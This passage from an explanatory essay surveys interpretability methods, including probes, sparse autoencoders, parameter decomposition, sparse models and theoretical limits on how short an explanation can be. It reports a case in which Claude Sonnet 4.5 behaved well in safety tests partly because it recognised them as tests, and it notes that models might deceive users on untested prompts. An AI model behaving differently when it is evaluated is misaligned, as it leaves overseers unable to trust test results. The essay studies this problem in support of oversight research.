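is close to 1 for women and 0 for men. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose the activations for a patient are (3, 1), where the second number is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the model's next step computes 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. A probe can read the patient's sex perfectly from the second number, even though the model multiplies that number by zero. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the number and see whether the output changes.

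Probes can still be very useful detectors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained them to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The probes were nearly perfect, even on requests disguised with tricks absent from their training data. But each probe detects only a property that someone chose to look for, and even a thousand probes would not show how the model combines those properties.

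### Catalogues of internal features

Sparse autoencoders seemed to remove the need to choose the questions in advance, because they learn their own list of features. They have also been built at large scale. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for every layer of a 2-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

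These catalogues are incomplete in ways that matter for prediction. The Haiku transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7% on Ameisen and colleagues' normalised measure, compared with 11.5% for the best transcoder of their small research model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

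A good reconstruction does not mean that the features are the right ones. An activation of (1, 1) could be the sum of a fever feature (1, 0) and a chest-pain feature (0, 1), or it could be a single feature for both together. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

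The features also depend on the size of the catalogue. A larger catalogue tends to split general features further, as in the "during" example, and researchers call this feature splitting. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Someone who trusted the label "American cities" would wrongly expect the feature to be active for both.

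Smith and colleagues tested whether the features were at least useful. If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of those concepts should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and work better on new kinds of input. The task was again to recognise harmful requests. The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 examples, including harmful requests disguised with role-play instructions and harmless requests that looked dangerous, then tested the detectors on requests disguised in other ways.

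A detector that used one feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

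The team decided in 2025 to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Its members still saw some use for the method, because the features had helped them spot accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, which a detector could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal such problems too. These results are stronger evidence about whether autoencoders are useful than about whether their features describe the model correctly. As Smith and colleagues point out, the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended.

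### Connections that hold for every prompt

A perfect catalogue would still be only a list of parts. To predict behaviour, one also needs to know how the features affect one another. In a transcoder, part of this influence is the same for every prompt. If a feature s writes along certain directions in the layers before a later feature t, and t reads along another direction, the fixed weight between them is

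V(s→t) = (sum of the directions s writes) · (direction t reads)

A table of all such weights would be something like a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

Most of the connections seem to have no function. The earlier network that fits three concepts into two neurons uses (1, 0) for fever and (−0.5, 0.87) for chest pain. If one feature writes the fever direction and a later one reads the chest-pain direction, the weight between them is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This weight arises only because the directions share too little space, not because of any medical relationship. Researchers call this interference. If the two features are never active on the same text, the weight never affects anything, but it looks as important in the table as a real connection.

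Interference was severe in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model. They looked up the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model say the name of a game, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. They then adjusted each weight for how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations, and E is an average over many texts. A weight of 0.9 between features that never occur together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if the fraction equals 5. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

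The adjusted weights depend on the texts used for the average, so they may not describe how the model handles unusual prompts. The adjustment also hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero even though the connection is important. Claude's features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features in roughly this way.

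Attention is a further obstacle because the influence it carries between positions in the text varies with the prompt. The fixed weights cover only influence that stays at one position, so the table leaves out the effect of "no" on the words after it in "no chest pain".

### Why two-digit addition could be mapped

Ameisen and colleagues obtained a readable map for one task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. Some features recognise one of the numbers, and others recognise a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The feature for answers ending in 5 in turn receives input from that combination and from the combination of 7 and 8. In their smaller model, the corresponding map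 has 2,931 features.

The researchers could also explain why the intermediate combinations have to exist. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number. Writing h(a, b) for this input, it follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive values for both terms on the left. Then at least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in a single step. This is a small example of a global claim, because it holds whichever numbers appear in the prompt.

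Addition suited this approach in three ways that questions about chest pain do not. The researchers could check every feature on every input. Restricting the map to a few thousand features removed most of the interference. The prompts also all had the same layout, so attention presumably worked in much the same way each time.

Even here, the map's predictions are imperfect. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" on the prompt 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

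### Decomposing the weights themselves

Features describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights that carry it out. Each layer's weights form tables of numbers called matrices, and the method writes each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along a direction v and writes that amount along a direction u. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) splits into one piece that doubles the first number of the input and another that triples the second. If the input is (5, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so removing it would not change the result. The aim is to split the matrix so that only a few pieces matter on any given input.

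Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a small language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for each token. Many had a clear role. For example, one piece in an attention layer responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another responds to words such as "and" and "or". Unlike transcoders, the method handles attention in the same way as the rest of the model. It also seems to avoid feature splitting, since allowing up to four times as many pieces hardly changed the number in use.

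Its most important property is a safeguard against explanations that work only on known examples. One could invent a separate piece for every training text, designed to reproduce the right output on that text. Together, the pieces would match the model perfectly on the training texts, but they would form a lookup table that is useless on new ones. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the pieces that do not matter on an input can be removed, kept or partly kept in any combination. During training, a search procedure looks for the combination that most disrupts the output.

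If this condition holds, local explanations can be combined. Suppose the pieces in set S₁ explain the model's output on prompt x₁, and those in S₂ explain its output on x₂. Both sets together should then still give the right output on each:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

One could in principle build up an account of the whole model by adding more prompts. With word scores and attribution graphs, there is no guarantee that this would work.

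The current decomposition falls short of this. The next table shows how well the small model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. Lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
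| Those that matter, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those that matter | 2.94 | 12% |

The safeguard is also weaker than it needs to be. When the search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, the output probabilities differed from the original model's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the difference was 40. Requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance is enough for local explanations to combine into an accurate global one.

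Researchers have interpreted only a few behaviours in detail, such as choosing "his" or "her" and closing brackets. In one test, they changed a single piece of the model by hand to alter which emoticons it predicts, so such pieces can be used to edit the model deliberately.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model decomposed in earlier work. The method splits a weight matrix into pieces, ties each piece to a feature in the activations, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, which is easier than working backwards from the model's final output. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model that had to pick the odd one out among five example texts was right 62% of the time with these pieces, but only 20% of the time with those of the earlier method, which is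 no better than chance. However, the main tests decomposed just one matrix in each model, so they show that the method can work inside a larger model but don't explain the model as a whole.

### Models with most of their weights set to zero

All of these methods try to untangle a model after training, but a model can also be trained to be less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

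The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it good at the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit for closing quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another detects which kind it is, and attention copies this information to the end of the text.

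The explanation of another circuit is one of the best examples so far of an explanation that predicts behaviour on new inputs. The circuit's task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the list grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.3. A nested list with two opening brackets among five tokens gives an average of 0.4, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They also correctly predicted that extra opening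 brackets in a comment before a simple list would make the model close the list with two brackets. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, so the explanation led to a finding about models whose circuits nobody had analyzed.

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and took about a day to interpret each one. Whether the circuits show what the full model does is also in dispute. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit severely damages performance on its task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a successful replication of the main results, but also evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. This concern is reasonable because the pruning procedure looks for any small circuit that can do the task, and the full model may not do it in exactly the same way. The correct predictions about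 brackets are good evidence for the bracket circuit but not for all the others.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain such models without choosing a task first. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, for example after verbs of speech such as "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

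Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 0.009, those places account for 10%. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect, the remaining places account for at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the text. It must also work on text the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule.

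In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that passed reliably. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still have no reliable short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Sparse models are hard to use in practice, mainly because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to match the leading ones.

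Researchers have trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

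### Models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs has trained a much larger readable model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), at a much lower cost. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the output, an extra layer expresses the model's activations as a sum of concepts. More than 33,000 of these concepts have names, which the company derived from labels on millions of documents. The model learns other, unnamed concepts during training, and a remainder term holds whatever the concepts don't capture.

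Because these parts add up, so do their effects on the score of each possible next token. In an invented example, "aspirin" has a score of 4.0, of which "heart disease" contributes 2.5, the unnamed concepts 1.0 and the remainder 0.5. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the layer is part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error between the explanation and the output. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining.

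According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the extra layer makes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In experiments with models of different sizes, the loss in performance was small and did not grow with scale, while measures of readability improved. This is good evidence against the view that readable language models must be weak.

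But the explanation covers only the last step. It shows that "heart disease" contributed 2.5, but an ordinary network with billions of parameters still computes how active that concept is. Knowing every concept by name would not be enough to predict which ones an unfamiliar patient record will activate.

A critical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if those concepts don't determine its decisions. The warning is too strong for the final step, where the concepts contribute to the output by design. The worry still partly applies, because a concept labelled "heart disease" may carry other information that helps the model predict the next token.

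### Full reverse engineering or partial understanding

The 67-million-parameter model appears to be the largest language model for which researchers have published a decomposition of every layer's weights. A trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times larger. Adding two numbers below 100 seems to be the broadest behaviour in a commercial model for which there is a readable map of connections that don't depend on the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards a complete account.

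Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for a global explanation of a large model. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach and argues for choosing problems where success can be measured today. It regrets having spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. Nanda (2025) makes the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recommends a range of partial tools, including probes, which he calls boring but effective.

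The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model misbehaved in 0% of its safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Researchers identified a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the rest of the model to correct the misleading result.

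One respondent to the DeepMind post objects that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. On this view, a field that accepts only problems with quick, measurable answers may never find a deeper theory. Another respondent answers that most progress comes from modest improvements. Goodfire, where much of the work on parameter decomposition takes place, remains committed to the larger goal, and its *On optimism for interpretability* argues that people can engineer even the most advanced systems to be understandable.

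Researchers disagree partly about whether a simple account exists. Smith and colleagues doubt that models contain a definite set of "true concepts". Gao and colleagues are more hopeful but accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Researchers also do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, so two groups could disagree about whether someone had achieved one.

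The two sides also want explanations for different purposes. The DeepMind team wants to detect and fix particular problems. The Sonnet example shows that partial understanding can be enough for that, but it worked because the researchers knew what to look for. A regulator also asks about inputs that would reveal a problem nobody has thought of. Partial tools can improve the chance of noticing such a problem, but they cannot rule it out.

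As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a leading model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusals. This would take less computation than explaining everything the model does. But someone would still have to choose the inputs, and the model might deceive its users on a prompt that nobody thought to include.

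## Why a complete global explanation cannot be short

There is a mathematical limit to how short a complete description of anything can be, whichever method people use to write it. This settles part of the dispute over whether a large model has a simple description. How much the limit matters depends on how much information the model contains and how complete its explanation has to be.

### The shortest program

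The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. The text "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is low. Any program that prints a record of two million coin flips almost certainly has to contain nearly the whole record. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because switching languages adds at most the length of a program that translates between them.

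The complexity K(f) of a model f is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Suppose a larger version of the hospital monitor uses 20 yes-or-no findings. A full table of its outputs has 1,048,576 one-bit entries. A short rule such as "sound the alarm if at least three findings are present" can replace some tables, but very few, because there are far fewer short programs than possible tables. Fewer than one table in 500 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the table itself.

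K(f) can be much smaller than the model. If a network with a billion weights were trained to compute the three-input alarm rule, K(f) would still be a few dozen characters. No general method can calculate K(f) either. Finding a program that computes f proves that K(f) is at most that program's length, but no general method can prove that a shorter program does not exist.

### An explanation simpler than the model

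Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to understand. The central theorem concerns explanations that are appreciably simpler than the model:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. It would then be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

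This follows almost directly from the definition, and it leaves open how often the explanation is wrong and by how much. The theorem applies equally to trivial and dangerous errors. If a model gives risks to ten decimal places, an explanation that rounds them to two differs from it on nearly every patient, but no clinician would care. The surrogate "sound the alarm if the culture is positive" differs from the monitor on only one combination of signs, but that error could be fatal.

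Rao also makes the stronger claim that, for a yes-or-no model whose outputs follow no pattern, any explanation appreciably shorter than the full table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong. An explanation could list the correct outputs for 51% of the inputs and give the rest whichever output is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most half of the remaining 49%, or 24.5% of all inputs, and would be about half as long as the table. The proof's counting argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. So accepting some errors can shorten an explanation a great deal, even for a patternless model.

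### Whether local explanations stay short

A local explanation has to match the model only in a neighbourhood of one input x₀. Rao proves that, for explanations of length at most k, the best local error is never greater than the best global error:

ε_local(k, x₀) ≤ ε_global(k)

The best local explanation of a given length has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global explanation of the same length, because the global explanation can also be used locally and a better local one may exist. The worst-case error is the largest difference between the explanation and the model on any input the explanation covers. This result does not extend to average error. A global explanation can have a small average error because its mistakes fall on rare inputs, and near one of those inputs even the best short local explanation may have a larger error than that average.

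Rao goes further and claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. The claim covers models whose inputs are numbers scaled from 0 to 1 and whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. For a neighbourhood of radius r and a maximum acceptable error δ, the claimed length is proportional to log(Lr/δ).

The proof works for small neighbourhoods. If L is 2 and δ is 0.1, the output within a radius of 0.05 of x₀ stays within 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of its value at x₀. A single number is therefore a good enough explanation there, and it takes few bits to write down.

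For a larger neighbourhood, the proof divides the space into small regions and gives each one its own constant. With a radius of 0.5, there are on the order of (2 × 0.5 / 0.1)ᵈ = 10ᵈ regions, which is 100 for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Rao argues that the explanation does not have to list all these constants, because a program can work out which region an input belongs to and return that region's constant. But if the program stores the constants, its length grows with the number of regions, and if it runs the model to compute them, it has to contain the model.

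The length in the proof covers only the values of L, r and δ. Two models can share all three even if one puts a patient's risk at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, so these values are not enough to explain either model. Rao's theorem about global explanations does count the stored constants, and its upper limit on explanation length is proportional to (L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ). Counting the constants in a local explanation gives a limit of roughly (Lr/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ), which also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

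This is an upper limit, and a model that is simple near x₀ needs far less. Still, a local explanation is guaranteed to be short only if the neighbourhood is small, and for text the neighbourhood may have to be tiny. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" raised the estimated risk of a heart attack by 0.70. If deleting one word counts as a distance of 1, L is at least 0.70, and an error of 0.1 allows a radius of at most 0.1 / 0.70 = 0.14. No other prompt is that close, so the guarantee covers only the original prompt.

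### An inequality for models that predict well

Rao's central theorem does not show that language models are complex. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well a model performs its task. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The task is complex, meaning that no short program can produce the right answers from the prompts.
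- The model performs well, meaning that it gives the right answers a high probability.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer as precisely as anyone wants.
- People can understand the explanation, which requires it to be short.

For one prompt x and one answer y, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + B|e| + 2 log₂(B|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

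Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The first term is 1 bit if this probability is 1/2 and 10 bits if it is 1/1,024, so it is small when the model predicts the answer well. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most B bits each. C(y | x), the complexity of the answer given the prompt, is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the prompt, and c is a constant, the same for every model, prompt and answer. In words, the bits needed to single out the answer using the model's probabilities, plus the length of the explanation in bits, cannot be much less than the complexity of the answer.

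The proof turns the explanation into a program. A computer can use a completely faithful explanation to compute the probability of every answer. It can then assign short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones, so that the code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce y, so their combined length cannot be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces y.

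Suppose a model has memorised a random string of 1,000 digits and reliably repeats it on request. The first term is then close to zero, while the string's complexity is about 3,300 bits. At 8 bits per character, a complete explanation of the model's response needs about 400 characters, ignoring the constant.

That is a minor obstacle, because the complexity of an answer cannot exceed roughly its own length, since a program can always contain the answer and print it. A diagnosis of "yes" or "no" has about one bit of complexity, and the constant c, which is negative in the proof, makes the inequality true for any explanation. Even for a 300-word answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than 300 words.

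A completely faithful explanation, as defined, also doesn't have to give reasons. For a single prompt, "The model answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1" meets the definition, although it gives a clinician no reason for the diagnosis. Suzuki and Wang note that their result also covers explanations of a model's internal states if those states are treated as part of the output. The output is then much longer, so the inequality can require a longer explanation.

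The limit is stricter when one explanation has to cover many answers, as a global explanation does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* by Li (2026) estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits to specify, even if we know it lies between 1500 and 2025. If a model reliably gives the correct founding years of a million institutions, and nobody can derive those years from anything else, a complete explanation of its answers needs about 9 million bits, or roughly 190,000 words, which would take more than 12 hours to read.

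The conclusion depends on the task being complex. If a model's task were to repeat its prompt, a perfect model would have a one-line explanation. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a task such as conversation, but they infer that it is high because programs did not write good text before large language models. This is reasonable evidence, but it does not establish how long an explanation would have to be.

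### Forty years of reading

Measurements of how much information language models can store give a rough length for a complete explanation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences with the model's help, and counted the reduction from the original size as memorised information.

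Models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they memorised levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the bits in a file of weights do not hold memorised data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters, filled to capacity, would hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. That is 5.25 billion words at 8 bits per character and 6 characters per word. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 40 years without stopping, or 120 years at eight hours a day. A full model with a trillion parameters would take about 570 years of non-stop reading.

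Other researchers have found lower capacities. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small Transformers that had to memorise random labels.

| Bits per parameter | Information in a full 70-billion-parameter model | Non-stop reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 31.5 gigabytes | 40 years |
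| 2 | 17.5 gigabytes | 22 years |
| 0.785 | 6.9 gigabytes | 9 years |

All three rows are long extrapolations. The random-sequence models had at most 20 million parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model is at least 3,500 times larger. Capacity seems to rise steadily with size among small models, but nobody has filled a large one with random data to check.

The calculation also assumes that the model is full and that nobody can compress what it holds. The first assumption is plausible, since Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what it could memorise at 3.6 bits per parameter. The second is more doubtful. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than they could memorise, the models memorised less about individual passages and learned more general patterns, some of which a shorter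 program might capture.

However, ordinary English carries much less than 8 bits of information per character, so an explanation people could read would be longer than the table suggests. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person can read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the explanation would take more than 60 years instead of 40.

Even if the true complexity were a hundredth of the highest estimate, reading the explanation non-stop would take almost five months.

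Low Kolmogorov complexity would not guarantee an understandable model either, because it ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, since it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation. But it would run for far longer than anyone could wait, and reading it would not help a person understand a particular move.

### Global questions that are easier to answer

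An explanation's length is separate from the work needed to find it, and some global questions take less work than their local versions. Bassan and colleagues studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that are enough to fix the output. They found that, for neural networks, finding the smallest set sufficient for one case is harder than finding the smallest set sufficient for all cases.

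In the hospital alarm example, a patient with all three signs has two minimal sufficient reasons, and the smaller is the culture alone. A search that starts with all three inputs and drops any that are not needed will miss the smaller reason if it drops the culture first, because the other two signs together are still sufficient. The result depends on the order in which inputs are dropped, and finding the smallest set may mean trying a huge number of combinations.

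The global version has only one minimal set of inputs, so the order of the checks makes no difference. A network with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 checks, one for each input, even though those inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

Each check is still hard. Finding two cases that agree on every input in a set but have different outputs is enough to show that the set is not globally sufficient. Showing that no such pair exists may require searching an enormous number of cases. Problems with this structure belong to a class called coNP, and the global question is among the hardest in that class. The local question adds a search over candidate sets and belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that this class is harder.

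Sometimes, however, local explanations are easier to compute than global ones. To test whether an input is indispensable to one output, one can change that input alone and run the network again. Testing whether it is indispensable in every case is a coNP problem. For simple linear models, it is also easier to find the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for one output than the smallest set that is sufficient in every case.

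These results do little to help anyone understand a language model. The global set must contain every input that is indispensable in at least one case. In a 1,000-token prompt, the token at position 500 is indispensable if the rest of the prompt asks the model to repeat it. The same is true of almost any other position, so the set would be nearly the whole prompt. From that set we would learn only that the output can depend on any part of the text, which we already knew, and not how it depends on the text.

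The proofs concern simple layered networks with yes-or-no outputs, though many carry over to numerical values. A chatbot's long answers would only increase the number of inputs that matter in at least one case.

### Partial explanations, stored facts and AI readers

The most practical reply to the length argument is to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, as Suzuki and Wang recommend. They conclude that rules for AI should assume that explanations will be incomplete. Their theorem and Rao's both concern explanations that match the model everywhere, so neither rules out a short, accurate explanation of one kind of behaviour. For example, a few sentences about the circuit that counts brackets by averaging were enough to correctly predict mistakes on new inputs.

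However, the theorems do not guarantee that a given behaviour has a short explanation. For example, whether a model refuses a dangerous request may depend on thousands of facts about chemicals and weapons. The theorems also do not show where a short explanation will fail. Suzuki and Wang leave measuring incomplete faithfulness to future work, so no corresponding limit yet exists for explanations that are allowed some errors.

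Another reply is that much of a model's information may not need explaining. A person can understand how to look things up in an encyclopaedia without reading it all. If most of the 40 years of reading were names and dates, one could put those in an appendix and explain only how the model uses them.

Li gives some support for this by distinguishing stored facts from skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Earlier research found that general ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. But across 100 models with downloadable weights, newer ones did not know noticeably more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This suggests that developers can compress skills in a way they cannot compress facts, so the part that needs explaining may be much smaller than the whole model.

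An explanation that leaves the facts in an appendix may still be long. At the highest estimate, a full model with 7 billion parameters would take about four years to read, and nobody knows how much of that would be facts. Li's test questions deliberately avoid anything a model could infer, so they provide little evidence about knowledge that falls between a fact and a skill. Much medical knowledge is of this kind, such as how much a particular symptom should raise suspicion of a disease in an elderly patient. Sometimes the facts themselves also need checking. If a model recommends a dangerous dose because it has stored the wrong number, an explanation that leaves the numbers in an appendix will not reveal the error.

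An AI system could also read the explanation. Suzuki and Wang treat long explanations as uninterpretable because of human limits, including the record for memorising pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. AI systems have different limits. A thousand copies of a model, each reading 100 words a second, could read 5.25 billion words in about 15 hours.

This weakens the argument about reading time, but reading is only part of the problem. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, the code and weights of an open model are already a completely faithful explanation of it. AI systems can read those files today, but nobody has yet gained a global understanding of a large model that way.

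People would also depend on what the AI reader told them. A short summary of the whole model would have the same limit as any other short explanation. Specific questions would work better, but some answers would be harder to check than others. If a hospital asked whether any prompt makes the model recommend a lethal dose, the AI could answer yes and supply the prompt, and the staff could run it. If it answered no, they would have to trust it, unless it could supply a proof that a computer could check. For large networks, there may be no proof short enough to be practical.

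## Why local explanations are distrusted in medical diagnosis

A doctor treating one patient needs an explanation of only one of the model's answers, which can be short even when an explanation of the whole model cannot be. Yet some of the strongest opposition to local explanations has come from medicine, where a convincing but wrong explanation can lead to the wrong treatment. The dispute began before doctors could consult language models, over models that read X-rays or estimated risks from patient records.

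### What a highlighted region leaves out

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. Suppose a model reports pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a saliency map colours the lower part of the left lung. The map shows which pixels most affected the output, but not what about them mattered. The model may have responded to a cloudy patch left by an infection, or to a tube inserted because the patient was already ill. The map also does not show what the model concluded about that area, which can also be clouded by fluid from heart failure.

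The clinician has to supply the missing reason. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) calls this the interpretability gap, which people tend to fill by assuming that the model used the feature they find important. A radiologist who sees an infection in the coloured area will probably conclude that the model detected it too. The map therefore looks reassuring whenever it highlights a medically sensible place, even if the model used the tube.

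A sensible-looking map gives the clinician little help in deciding whether to accept a particular diagnosis. Ghassemi and her co-authors still accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model over many cases, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025).

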